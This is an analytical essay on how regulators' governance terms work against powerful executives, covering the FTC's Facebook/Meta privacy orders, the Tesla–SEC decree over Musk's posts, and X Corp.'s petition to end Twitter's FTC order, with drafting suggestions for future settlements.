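The FTC considered making Zuckerberg personally subject to its first Facebook order. An early draft named him as a respondent, according to Gulf News' *Zuckerberg could still escape personal liability*, but the final 2012 order named only the company. When the question came up again in 2019, Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter wrote that the FTC should have sued both Facebook and Zuckerberg, MIT Technology Review reported.

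Chopra thought the FTC already had enough evidence to charge Zuckerberg with violating the 2012 order. He argued that Zuckerberg controlled Facebook so tightly that the central decisions could hardly have gone ahead without him. The FTC had not questioned Zuckerberg under oath, and Chopra pointed out that the majority cited no sworn interviews with Zuckerberg or any other Facebook executive.

The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 order against Facebook gives Mark Zuckerberg duties only as chief executive, so the duty to sign compliance certifications passes to his successor if he leaves the job. An order against him personally could have restricted how he voted his shares and continued to bind him if he moved to another company.

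The two dissenters also objected to the release, the part of a settlement in which the government gives up claims. The order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia resolved every claim that Facebook, its officers or its directors had violated the 2012 order before June 12, 2019, including violations the FTC did not know about. For other violations of the FTC Act, the release covered only consumer-protection claims the FTC already knew of. Chopra could not find another FTC order with so broad a release. In a dissent quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2019), Slaughter called the release "unjustified by our investigation".

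Chopra considered this unequal treatment. The FTC regularly charges the heads of small companies, and on the day it released Zuckerberg, it announced a case against Alexander Nix, the former chief executive of Cambridge Analytica. Under the Justice Department's guidelines, its lawyers should preserve claims against individuals if they settle with a company before they have finished investigating those individuals.

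Simons replied that years of litigation would probably have won less. He also suggested that the settlement achieved more than the FTC would have by questioning Zuckerberg and leaving him exposed to legal liability. Chopra was more critical, telling NPR that the FTC had "traded it away for a higher fine" (WGCU, 2019). The settlement also included the certificates and the other governance terms, but Chopra was right that the FTC gave up the chance to learn what Zuckerberg had known.

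Privacy groups raised the release in court. The government answered that it knew of no other violations of the FTC Act after an extensive investigation, and that it could still sue over any it discovered later. Judge Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted this. The answer is reasonable for the Act, but it does not explain why the FTC should also give up claims over unknown violations of the 2012 order, as Kelly acknowledged in a footnote.

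Facebook's shareholders later claimed that the company had overpaid to protect Zuckerberg. If so, they paid for a benefit that went largely to the chief executive. In 2021 a Delaware judge, Joseph Slights, ordered Facebook to give them more documents. He cited a paper by the company's own lawyers and said that nothing so far explained why Facebook would pay more than its "(apparently) maximum exposure", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Questions Why Facebook May Have Overpaid in Data Privacy Settlement* (2021). The defendants settled in July 2025, one day after the trial began, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials* (2025), so the court never ruled on the claim.

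The release did not prevent state attorneys general from bringing their own cases. In December 2019, Chopra told states investigating Facebook that "the ball really is in your court" (Brody and Larson, 2019, *FTC Democrat Tells States*).

Chopra's most useful suggestion, which would have required little change to the deal, was that the FTC could have asked Facebook to attest that it knew of no violations beyond those in the complaint. A drafter can strengthen this by adding a term that cancels the release if the attestation proves false. A company that wants the release then has a good reason to search its records before it signs. Facebook might have refused to attest, but the FTC would then have known to investigate further.

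### Orders and lawsuits against named executives

The FTC named James Cory Rellas, chief executive of the alcohol delivery company Drizly, in its case against the company after a hacker stole data on about 2.5 million customers in 2020. The FTC alleged that Drizly and Rellas had known about security problems for two years, and that Rellas had hired senior executives for other functions but none to take charge of security. The FTC made its order final in January 2023. Under the order, if Rellas later runs a company that collects data on more than 25,000 people, or has senior responsibility for security at one, he must ensure that it has a security programme.

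This gives Rellas a duty that continues even if he changes jobs. It also avoids the problem of the certification chain, because the FTC can ask whether his next company has a security programme without first proving that he lied. Commissioner Christine Wilson, who had voted for the Facebook settlement, supported the case against Drizly but objected to naming Rellas. She thought the chief executive of a large business has to choose which risks deserve personal attention, and that the FTC was substituting its judgment for his. Her worry is reasonable for a single missed warning, but less so when a company ignores its own security failures for two years. Because Rellas settled, no court decided whether the FTC could have won against him.

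A contested case against a chief executive is much harder. In the litigation over social media's effects on young people, a federal judge in California dismissed the claims against Zuckerberg for his role as a corporate officer, ZwillGen reports. The judge held that controlling a company is not enough to make an executive liable, and that the plaintiffs had to show what Zuckerberg personally did wrong.

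Florida faces a similar challenge in its suit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, accuses several OpenAI entities of deceptive and unfair practices and of creating a public nuisance with ChatGPT. It seeks to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". To connect him with the alleged harm, Florida claims he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and personally chose which features went into production.

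These allegations go beyond Altman's being in charge. If emails or testimony show that he approved a particular feature after staff warned him about it, Florida will have the kind of evidence the California judge found missing against Zuckerberg. If they show only that he ran the company, his lawyers can make the argument that worked for Zuckerberg. A settlement could make a later case easier to prove by requiring Altman to sign for each major release and list the warnings he had received.

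## Judging the results at Meta since 2020

Outsiders can count what Meta has done under the order more easily than they can tell whether any of it helped. Meta publishes its privacy spending, and its proxy statement gives the number of committee meetings. Prevented harm leaves much less evidence. If a reviewer persuades a team to drop a risky feature, nobody outside the company hears about it, including the users whose data would have leaked.

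Counts of reported incidents are ambiguous too. If Larkfield reports 5 incidents to the FTC one year and 12 the next, its safeguards may have got worse, or its new staff may have found leaks that the old staff would have missed. Only someone who can examine the incidents can tell which. At Meta that means the assessor and the government, and the public sees little of what they know. The FTC has blacked out most of what it published about the assessor's findings, and Meta does not have to publish the quarterly certificates.

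Meta said in January 2025 that it had invested more than $8 billion in privacy since 2019, a little over 1% of its revenue in those years. By its own count, the product, engineering and operations staff who worked mainly on privacy grew from a few hundred at the end of 2019 to more than 3,000 at the end of 2023. Meta did build a programme, but it is harder to say how much of it the order caused, because European privacy law and the Cambridge Analytica scandal pushed the company in the same direction.

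### What the assessor found in the first six months

Facebook chose Protiviti, a consulting firm, as its assessor, and the FTC and the Justice Department approved the choice. Protiviti's first report covered October 25, 2020 to April 22, 2021. Some of its findings became public in May 2023, when the FTC issued an order to show cause. The order formally required Meta to explain why the agency should not rewrite the 2020 order.

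The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* quotes Protiviti's finding that the foundations of an effective programme were in place but that "substantial additional work is required". The FTC considered the gaps serious and numerous enough to put the public at substantial risk. It removed the number of gaps and nearly all the details from the public version, and WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023) pointed out that readers could not tell what Protiviti had found. The headings left in the public version include risk assessment, privacy review, outside developers, incidents, data deletion and staff training. The FTC added that the problems with outside developers involved "the same areas that precipitated" its previous case.

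The assessor's report is the best evidence that part of the new order worked. A firm that Facebook had selected wrote a report critical enough for the FTC to build a case on, whereas assessments under the 2012 order had looked clean during the alleged violations.

The FTC took 22 months to act on the report, which Meta submitted on July 1, 2021. According to Meta, FTC staff sent 15 letters with more than 530 requests, received the last answers in May 2022, and then said nothing for almost a year.

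The FTC also accused Meta of breaking two promises to users. Facebook said in April 2018 that it would cut off an app's access to a person's data if that person had not used the app for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving data until June 2020. Facebook also told parents that children using Messenger Kids, its messaging app for children under 13, could talk only to contacts the parents had approved. Coding errors in 2018 and 2019 let some children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved.

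Neither episode tests the governance terms much. Facebook had fixed the Messenger Kids errors by July 2019, before the order took effect. Facebook itself found the error with inactive apps on June 16, 2020, and told the FTC within two weeks. That was good conduct, but the new privacy programme was not due until October, and the first certificate was not due until the following year.

### Meta's reply and the proposed freeze

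In its formal reply, Meta (2024) denied violating the order. It pointed out that Protiviti had also called the programme "appropriately comprehensive", and argued that most of the gaps concerned standards Meta had set for itself. For example, the order requires Meta to train its employees, but Meta chose to train interns and contract workers too, and Protiviti measured completion across all of them. Meta added that it had since fixed the gaps, that Protiviti's 2023 report found no gaps in the vast majority of safeguards, and that the FTC had not identified any harmed users.

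The training example is persuasive, since a company should not be worse off for training more people than it has to. The argument about harm is weaker, because the order requires safeguards against risks, and a safeguard can be inadequate before anyone exploits it. Outsiders cannot settle the rest of the dispute, because the public version of Meta's reply also omits the important numbers, such as the share of safeguards that had no gaps.

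Meta's experts raised a more general objection. Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general who had monitored Volkswagen's compliance for the government, wrote that a first review of a company this size should find gaps, and that finding none would worry him more. He argued that if the FTC treats each gap as grounds for a harsher order, companies will stop looking for them. This is a real difficulty for anyone drafting such an order, but if gaps never have consequences, the assessor's findings are only advice. A drafter could penalize delay instead, so that Larkfield owes nothing for a gap its assessor finds in March but owes $10,000 a day if it has not closed the gap by September.

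The FTC (2023) wanted much more than that. It voted three to zero to propose barring Meta from profiting from data about users under 18, and forbidding any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. The second proposal would have given the assessor a power that nobody, including the board committee, had under the 2019 order.

Meta's objections to the details of the freeze were strong. The proposal did not define "material". Read literally, it would have stopped Meta from changing a font size, and a gap that affected only Instagram would have blocked improvements to WhatsApp. Changes made solely to protect privacy were exempt, but engineers rarely change a product for only one reason. Meta also complained that the freeze would turn the assessor into a manager without a manager's duties to shareholders. A narrower rule could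 meet most of these objections, for instance by blocking only launches that depend on the faulty safeguard.

Two smaller proposals concerned the governance terms directly. One would have required one member of the privacy committee to have worked recently at a nonprofit on privacy, civil liberties or consumer protection, and the other would have required Meta to publish its quarterly certificates. Meta replied that the FTC's findings did not discuss the board or the committee, let alone criticise them. It also quoted the commissioners who had approved the 2019 settlement, who had praised it as better than anything a court would order. They had written that the FTC could not prove Facebook's board structure was illegal, so a court was unlikely to order "any corporate governance reforms".

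### The dispute over who may change the order

The FTC has not decided whether Meta broke the order, because the two sides have argued for more than three years about whether the agency may reopen it. Meta first asked Judge Kelly, who had approved the settlement, to stop the proceeding. Kelly refused in November 2023. He held that he had no jurisdiction over changes to the privacy terms, which were in an attachment to his order, because they became binding only when the FTC adopted them.

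Two days later Meta filed a second suit, claiming that the proceeding was unconstitutional, partly because the FTC was acting as both prosecutor and judge and Meta would not get a jury. Another judge, Randolph Moss, declined to halt the proceeding, and in March 2024 so did the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The court noted that Meta had given up its right to challenge the modified order when it settled (D.C. Circuit, 2024). It wrote that of Meta's five constitutional arguments, "none has a likelihood of success", as quoted in the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*. In that decision, issued after a November 2024 hearing, the FTC concluded that it may modify consent orders.

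At the hearing, Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman two months later, asked why the agency was not seeking to hold Meta in contempt. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that rewriting an order because a company had violated it seemed "foreign" to him. His question was a good one, because contempt would have required the FTC to prove that Meta had breached the existing terms, whereas a modification could add terms that Meta had never accepted.

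In May 2025 the appeals court reversed Kelly's ruling. Randolph (2025), in *United States v. Facebook, Inc*, wrote for the court that the text of the documents did not settle whether the attachment was part of the judge's order, but Kelly's 2020 opinion did. Kelly had described the privacy terms as relief the court was imposing and warned Facebook of harsher treatment if it violated them. The appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether the FTC could change the terms.

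That ruling may help the government, because if the privacy terms belong to the court's order, the government can ask Kelly to hold Meta in contempt for breaching them. It also gives Meta a better argument that the FTC cannot rewrite the terms alone. Meta's lawyers renewed their motion in early 2026, arguing that an agency may not modify a court's final judgment (MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*). The government answered that Meta had settled knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders, and that an appeals court can review the result (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026)). The two sides were still arguing the point before Kelly in November 2026 (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

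The 2020 settlement should have specified who could modify its privacy terms, on what grounds, and in which forum. That would have avoided much of the dispute over whether the FTC can change them. In its 2012 settlement, Facebook agreed that the FTC could alter the order in the same way as any other FTC order. Meta argues that the 2020 order contains no such clause, and that it would not have paid $5 billion for terms that the FTC could change at will.

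In September 2026 a jury in New Mexico state court found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, about subjects including data privacy and its investigation of app developers after Cambridge Analytica (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). The next month a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, five times the FTC's penalty, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The case concerned Meta's statements to the public and did not enforce the FTC's order. It suggests that an ordinary suit over false statements can sometimes reach a result while courts are still deciding jurisdiction in a dispute over a settlement's terms.

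### Automated reviews and a smaller risk team

In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors generally had to approve a change before a team could release it. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire about its product and usually receives an instant AI decision that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements. It can ask for a human review but normally does not have to.

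Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. According to documents NPR saw, Meta was also considering automation in more sensitive areas, such as risks to young users. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at the company, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have no incentive to become experts.

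In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, reportedly more than 100. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, told staff that automation had made compliance more accurate and reliable and that the company needed fewer people in some roles. Meta described the cuts as a sign that the programme had matured.

Meta may be right about routine changes, because software applies the same rule to every questionnaire and a tired reviewer may not. But the software depends on answers from people who usually want to launch, and a chain of certificates has the same weakness.

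The order did not prevent any of this. It requires a privacy review before launch but does not require a human to conduct it, so automating the review is not obviously a breach. The officers' protection from dismissal made no difference either, because Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, is one of the officers the order protects, and he was leading the change. It is not publicly known whether the committee questioned him about it.

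A company can automate reviews and still check them. Larkfield's 400 reviews a year take 800 working days. If software handled 360 of them, people would need 80 days for the remaining 40. Larkfield could spend another 72 days repeating 36 of the automated reviews, chosen at random, and would still save more than four-fifths of the work. Its committee would then learn each year how often the software had missed something.

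### The WhatsApp security suit

Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and could copy it without leaving a trace, and that the company was failing to deal with the takeover of more than 100,000 accounts a day. He said these failures violated the 2020 order. He also said he lost his job in February 2025 because he had repeatedly warned his managers and had written to Zuckerberg. Meta said it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were distorted. The Labor Department had already rejected his retaliation complaint.

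Baig has not done well in court so far. He is on the fourth version of his complaint, and in October 2026 Meta asked the judge to dismiss it permanently. According to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*, Meta argues that he is repeating theories the court has already rejected and still has not shown that the managers who allegedly retaliated knew about his protected complaints. These arguments concern retaliation law, and no court has decided whether 1,500 engineers had that access.

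If Baig's account is true, the order failed in two ways: Meta did not find and control material risks to users' information as the order requires, and Baig was not protected when he reported them, because the order's protection from dismissal covers the designated compliance officers but not a security chief. If his account is false, the programme may have worked as intended, and Meta dismissed a manager for ordinary reasons.

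His letter to Zuckerberg matters for the certificates because anything Zuckerberg knows personally counts when he signs them. A prosecutor would still have to prove that Zuckerberg read the letter, believed it, and knew that the problem made the certificate false.

### What is known about the committee and the certificates

As of early December 2026, no public record shows the privacy committee overruling Meta's management. It has few opportunities to do so, because it has no veto over products. The lack of a record is equally consistent with the committee changing managers' minds through private questions and with it accepting whatever it heard. Minutes of its meetings might show which happened, but Meta does not publish them.

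The FTC has not publicly challenged a certificate either, partly because of the timing of its case. Protiviti's first review ended in April 2021, just as the duty to certify was beginning, so the failures the FTC alleged came from a period that no certificate had to cover.

Over the next two years, Zuckerberg and the compliance officers had to certify every quarter that the programme complied "in all material respects". By Meta's own account, Protiviti had not yet confirmed all of the repairs when it issued its second report in the summer of 2023. The signers could certify honestly if they thought the open gaps were immaterial, and they hid nothing from the FTC, which already had Protiviti's report. But the FTC learns very little from a certificate that can be signed whether or not dozens of findings are open.

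Publishing the certificates would at least have let outsiders compare them with later events. Meta objected that this would be compelled speech and that no finding justified it. In EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order*, privacy groups called the whole order "ineffective" but acknowledged that they did not know the full extent of the violations. Their judgment goes further than the public evidence supports. The assessor's review produced useful findings, but the committee and the certificates have not yet been publicly tested.

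### What the shareholders obtained

The shareholder suit over the 2019 settlement could have provided such a test, at least for the board that agreed to it. The investors claimed that directors had failed to stop repeated privacy violations and had then overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), the suit was the first in Delaware to reach trial on a claim that directors had failed in their duty of oversight. The parties settled in July 2025, so Zuckerberg did not have to testify.

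The settlement amount stayed sealed until November 2025, when court filings showed it was $190 million (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million* (2025)). That equals 3.8% of the FTC's penalty. Insurers pay the money, which goes to Meta because the shareholders sued on the company's behalf. A settlement that insurers pay gives directors little financial reason to behave differently, although two days of trial and years of litigation are still unpleasant.

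Meta also agreed to governance terms that require it to strengthen its privacy monitoring, make it harder to retaliate against employees who point out privacy problems, and adopt a code of conduct for directors on conflicts of interest and legal compliance (Insurance Journal, 2025). The Delaware court approved the settlement in the spring of 2026. The retaliation term is the most promising because it can protect people outside the small group of officers whom the FTC's order covers. It came too late to protect Baig, and there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

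### Evidence from other companies

Judging whether governance terms work in general requires looking at more than one company. For *Corporate Governance in the Courtroom* (2010), the law professor Jessica Erickson collected the suits that shareholders filed on behalf of companies in federal courts over one year in the mid-2000s, and read the settlements. The companies seldom recovered much money, and governance reforms were more common. Erickson compared the reforms with existing research on whether such practices benefit companies, and found little support for many of them.

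Erickson attributes this to incentives. Shareholders' lawyers need to show a judge some benefit to justify their fees, and a company will readily accept a reform that costs it little. Government lawyers don't earn fees this way, but they also like to announce an impressive settlement. Erickson did not track whether the companies then broke the law less often, so her study is evidence about how the parties choose reforms and only indirect evidence about the reforms' effects.

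Research on criminal cases comes closer to measuring effects. Federal prosecutors often agree not to pursue a company, or to postpone the case, if it pays a penalty and reforms itself. Wulf Kaal and Timothy Lacine (2014) read 271 of these agreements from 1993 to 2013 and classified their terms. Most required changes to governance or compliance, such as new duties for the board, more compliance staff or outside monitoring. Reading the agreements shows what prosecutors asked for, but not whether the companies improved. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether the agreements worked.

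In *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (2023), Lindsey Gallo, Kendall Lynch and Rimmy Tomy compared later violations at companies whose settlement agreements required an outside monitor with those at companies whose agreements did not. Violations were 18% to 25% lower while a monitor was in place, but the improvement did not last after the monitor left.

This result is encouraging for a twenty-year order with a permanent assessor, but it casts doubt on the hope, which the FTC's chairman held in 2019, that a few years of supervision will change a company's culture. The study is a limited guide to Meta because prosecutors do not assign monitors at random, and companies with monitors may differ from those without in ways that also affect their later conduct. A monitor is also much more like the assessor than like a board committee, so the study does not directly support the committee.

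Jennifer Arlen and Marcel Kahan (2017) offer a reason why results might vary so much between companies. They argue that prosecutors should impose governance duties only where managers personally gain from tolerating misconduct. In other cases, a large enough fine gives the company a reason to police itself, and the company usually knows how to do that better than a prosecutor does. Meta seems to fit the first case in part. Its founder cannot easily lose his job over a fine that falls on all shareholders, but he owns enough of the company to bear a substantial share of the cost.

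A drafter can make the next settlement easier to judge. It could require Larkfield to publish each year how many launches its reviewers rejected or changed, and how many went ahead over an objection. Those numbers would still depend on what the product teams submitted. For a more direct measure, the assessor could add 20 invented proposals to the review queue, each with a known privacy flaw, and count how many the reviewers caught. If people caught 17 and the software that replaced them caught 11, the committee could ask management about the difference at its next meeting.

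## When the controlling owner resists: Tesla and Twitter

Meta kept its committee, compliance officers and assessor in place while it fought the FTC in court. Elon Musk resisted more directly at two companies. He was running Tesla when it settled with the SEC in 2018, and he bought Twitter in 2022, five months after it settled with the FTC.

### What Tesla and Musk agreed to

On August 7, 2018, Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share and had "funding secured". The SEC sued him for fraud in September, alleging that he had not worked out even the basic terms with an investor. He agreed to settle two days later. The SEC (2018) also charged Tesla with lacking proper controls over Musk's posts, which gave the agency a reason to demand governance changes as well as money.

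Corbett (2018), in *Elon Musk and the SEC Reach a Deal*, reported that Musk would give up the chairmanship for three years and that he and Tesla would each pay $20 million. Tesla had to add two independent directors and create a permanent committee of independent directors to oversee Musk's public statements. Musk needed approval before publishing anything about Tesla that "reasonably could contain" information material to shareholders. Fortune's *Tesla’s SEC Deal May Finally Throttle Elon Musk’s Dominance* (2018) suggested the deal could bring the reform governance experts had wanted for years.

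Tesla carried out the terms that an outsider could check. Robyn Denholm, already a director, became chair in November 2018. Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, a Walgreens executive, and Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, joined the board in December. The settlement did not bar Musk's friends from serving as directors, and two months before he joined, Ellison had called Musk a close friend and Tesla his second-largest investment.

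That December Musk told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that nobody at Tesla was reviewing his posts. Asked whether Denholm would watch over him, he called the idea unrealistic, because he was the largest shareholder and could get whatever he wanted by calling a vote. He was exaggerating. Musk held about 22% of the votes, so he was not a controlling shareholder, and for a majority of all votes he would have needed about 36% of everyone else's:

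(50 − 22) ÷ (100 − 22) ≈ 0.36

But directors can depend on a chief executive for money as well as votes. Denholm made about $280 million by selling some of the stock options she earned as a Tesla director. Kathaleen McCormick, the Delaware judge who cancelled Musk's pay package in January 2024, cited this wealth and wrote that Denholm took a "lackadaisical approach to her oversight obligations". The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's package in December 2025 because it thought the cancellation went too far. The SEC could have reduced this dependence by limiting members of the new committee to a fixed cash fee.

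### The approval rule

On February 19, 2019, Musk wrote that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year, though Tesla had forecast at most 400,000 deliveries. The lawyer Tesla had designated to approve his posts saw this one only after he published it, and helped him write a correction about four hours later. The SEC asked the court to hold Musk in contempt. It then learned that he had not submitted any posts for approval since Tesla adopted its policy in December.

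Musk's lawyers answered that he had judged the post immaterial and that the policy left this judgment to him. This defence had some merit because the policy required approval only for posts that could be material. Someone had to decide which posts those were before the lawyer saw them, and Tesla had given that decision to the person who wanted to publish.

Judge Alison Nathan did not hold Musk in contempt. She told both sides to put their "reasonableness pants on" and negotiate, and in April 2019 they added to the order a list of subjects that Musk could write about only with a securities lawyer's approval. The list included Tesla's finances, unpublished production figures, possible mergers, and his own sales of Tesla shares. A majority of the independent directors could add to it.

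Tesla still decided how to read the list. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on letters in which the SEC complained about two more unapproved posts. In July 2019 Musk had written that he hoped to make about 1,000 solar roofs a week by the end of the year. Tesla called this "wholly aspirational" and therefore not a forecast. In May 2020 he wrote that Tesla's share price was too high, and the shares fell about 10% that day. Tesla called the post a personal opinion. The SEC replied that Tesla had "abdicated the duties required of it by the court's order", but the agency did not go back to court.

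The SEC may have doubted that a judge who avoided a contempt finding over a wrong production figure would make one over an opinion about the share price. Tesla's independent directors could have ended both arguments without a judge by adding solar roofs and the share price to the list. A committee that leaves such a power unused lets the company say that someone independent is in charge, while the agency has to argue with the company's lawyers about each post.

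A log of the posts Musk submitted for approval would have exposed the problem sooner. If Tesla had sent one to the SEC each month, the January 2019 log would have been blank, and the SEC could have asked why before he wrote about the 500,000 cars.

### Musk's challenges in court

In November 2021 Musk asked his followers whether he should sell 10% of his Tesla shares. The SEC sent subpoenas to find out whether anyone had approved the post. Musk asked the court to end the decree. He argued that he had signed it only to protect Tesla from a damaging lawsuit, that the approval rule violated his freedom of speech, and that the SEC was harassing him.

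Judge Lewis Liman rejected these arguments in April 2022. He wrote that Musk could not knowingly make an agreement and then retract it once the lawsuit had become "a distant memory". A federal appeals court agreed in May 2023. It counted only three SEC inquiries into Musk's posts since 2018 and held that he could not reopen the decree just because he had changed his mind. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2024, which left the approval rule in force. The rule has no end date, but the ban on Musk chairing the board expired in 2021.

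The courts therefore protected the decree more firmly than the SEC enforced it. The SEC's next case against Musk, over his late disclosure of the Twitter shares he was buying, is unlikely to deter him either. The $1.5 million settlement equals 1% of the $150 million that investors allegedly lost. *Judge approves Musk’s $1.5m SEC Twitter settlement despite ‘red flags’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a judge approved it in July 2026 but warned that it was a small fraction of the alleged harm.

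### The order that Musk inherited at Twitter

Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target ads. According to the FTC, this violated a 2011 order that barred Twitter from misrepresenting its privacy practices. The Department of Justice's *Twitter Agrees with DOJ and FTC to Pay $150 Million Civil Penalty* announced the settlement in May 2022. The commissioners approved it four to zero, and it runs until 2042 (California Business and Consumer Services Agency [BCSA], 2026).

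X Corp., as Musk renamed Twitter, attached the full order to its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), in which it asks the FTC to end the order. Like Facebook's, the order requires privacy reviews before launch and an outside assessor whom the FTC approves. Its rule for reporting incidents is better than Facebook's because it covers any unauthorised access affecting 250 or more users and starts the 30-day reporting period when the company discovers the incident.

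Under the order, Twitter had to designate a "qualified" employee to be responsible for the programme, give the written programme to its board every quarter, and send the FTC a yearly certificate from a senior manager. But the order doesn't create a board committee or protect anyone from dismissal.

The FTC may have seen less need for a committee because Twitter had no controlling shareholder. But Musk had agreed to buy the company a month before the order took effect. He completed the purchase on October 27, 2022, took Twitter private and became its only director, so reports to the board went only to him. A clause like Facebook's would have required him to appoint independent directors, because the order binds the company's successors.

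### Resignations before the first deadline

Musk dismissed about half of Twitter's 7,500 employees on November 4. The chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer resigned on November 9, and the chief privacy officer resigned the next day. David Roque of Ernst & Young, then the assessor, later testified that Twitter had also lost its "entire internal audit team".

The order gave Twitter 180 days to set up its privacy programme, so the officers left less than two weeks before the deadline.

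| Date | Event | Did Twitter have to tell the FTC? |
|---|---|---|
| October 27, 2022 | Musk takes control, and the general counsel's post falls vacant | Yes, of the sale, within 14 days; no, of the vacancy |
| November 9 | The security and compliance chiefs resign | Only if one of them was its contact for the FTC |
| November 10 | The privacy chief resigns | Only if that person was its contact for the FTC |
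| November 22 | Deadline for the programme | No |
| January 21, 2023 | Deadline for a sworn compliance report | Yes, in detail |

The FTC could read about the resignations in the press, and on November 10 it said it was following events at Twitter "with deep concern". If the company had been less famous, the FTC might have had to wait ten weeks for the compliance report to learn that anything was wrong.

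The vacancies did not clearly violate the order, which set no deadline for replacing the responsible employee. Musk told staff that Twitter would do whatever it took to comply. But according to The Verge, a company lawyer had warned colleagues that engineers would now have to "self-certify" compliance. In 2023 the Justice Department told a court that former employees had said Twitter launched its new paid subscription too quickly to follow its usual privacy and security review. The launch may not have breached the new review rule either, because the 180 days were not over.

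European law dealt with the vacancy better. It requires companies like Twitter to have a data protection officer and to give the regulator that person's contact details. Twitter's privacy chief had also held this role, and within four days of the resignation Twitter had told Ireland's regulator who would fill it temporarily.

### Employees who cited the order

In December 2022 Musk invited several journalists to examine Twitter's internal records for a series of stories called the Twitter Files. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, described what happened in a February 2024 letter to Congress. Musk told staff to give one of the journalists full access to everything. Longtime security employees feared that this would expose users' private information and violate the order, so they kept the journalists from using the company's systems directly, and other employees operated the systems for them.

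The text of the order supports the employees' concern. Twitter had to assess the risks in writing before starting any new practice that gave someone access to users' information. An employee could tell the new owner that the company could face penalties if it skipped the assessment, without having to argue that his project was a bad idea. Managers responsible for privacy also had to receive and sign for a copy of the order, so they had reason to know what it required.

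The employees succeeded partly because they found another way to give Musk most of what he wanted, and the journalists still published their stories. Refusing would have been much riskier without a lawful alternative to offer. The order does not prohibit the company from firing someone for refusing to violate it, and Musk later said he had cut the staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. A settlement could protect employees who refuse an instruction they believe in good faith would violate it, and let them send the instruction to the assessor.

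Khan gave this account while defending the FTC against a House investigation, so she had a reason to stress that the order had worked. X's public petition describes the invitation to the journalists but not the access Musk first ordered.

### X's case that the FTC was harassing it

X thinks the FTC used the order to punish Musk for his views on free speech. In a letter of December 13, 2022, FTC staff told Twitter to "[i]dentify all journalists and other members of the media" to whom it had given access to internal records. They named four and asked why Twitter had given the access. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which supports the petition, cites a House subcommittee's finding that the FTC also sought all communications "relating to" Musk.

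The FTC had a legitimate reason to ask about the journalists, despite X's claim that one was "difficult to conceive", because a privacy order should prevent outsiders from reading users' private messages. But the FTC asked for more than it needed. To protect users, it had to know who had access to which data, and under what controls. Musk's reasons for inviting these particular journalists had little to do with that.

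X Corp. is careless with numbers in its petition. In one place it says it has answered more than 200 demand letters since the takeover. Elsewhere it counts more than 200 demands for information and documents, in letters that arrived about every two weeks until mid-2023. At that rate, 200 letters would have taken almost eight years. The FTC did send letters more often than it had while investigating the original violation, when it sent about 15 in two years. Mass departures at a company under a new order would explain some of the increase, but they do not show that every question was necessary.

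Roque's testimony is more troubling for the FTC. He said he "felt as if the FTC was trying to influence the outcome" before his review began, and that staff expected him to find deficiencies. Ernst & Young resigned as assessor in early 2023. The staff had good reason to expect deficiencies because the compliance managers had just left. But an assessor who feels pressured to find them is not independent, and the company can dismiss a damning report as the agency's work. In November 2023 a federal magistrate judge in California refused to lift the order or stop the FTC from questioning Musk under oath.

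### The request to end the order

In May 2026, X petitioned the FTC to cancel the order or end it by December 31, 2026, before the company has to spend money on its next assessment. The FTC (2026) took public comments until July 2 and said the commissioners would then vote. As of early December 2026, no decision was publicly known.

X argues, among other things, that the company which settled "no longer exists". It bases this partly on the departures of the privacy, security and legal chiefs, who it says oversaw the conduct behind the FTC's complaint. Accepting this argument would let an owner lose the people who ran a required programme and then use their absence as a reason to end it. X's description of the chiefs is also doubtful, because Lea Kissner, the security chief who resigned, took that job in 2022, and the conduct had ended in September 2019.

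In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), three senators replied that any company could escape an order this way, by merging or changing its name. They pointed out that the order covers Twitter's "successors and assigns" and that Musk knew about the order when he bought the company.

X's best evidence is that its new assessor, FTI Consulting, found no material noncompliance in the two years to May 2025, according to the petition. If that is right, X rebuilt a programme that had lost most of its leaders. But it did so while an assessor was checking, and the research on corporate monitors gives some reason to expect standards to slip after the checking stops.

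X's argument about cost is weaker. X puts the total at about $16.6 million since 2022, including 13,000 hours of staff time. That is about 3,250 hours a year, or fewer than two full-time employees, so it is hard to accept X's further claim that the order is holding back American AI.

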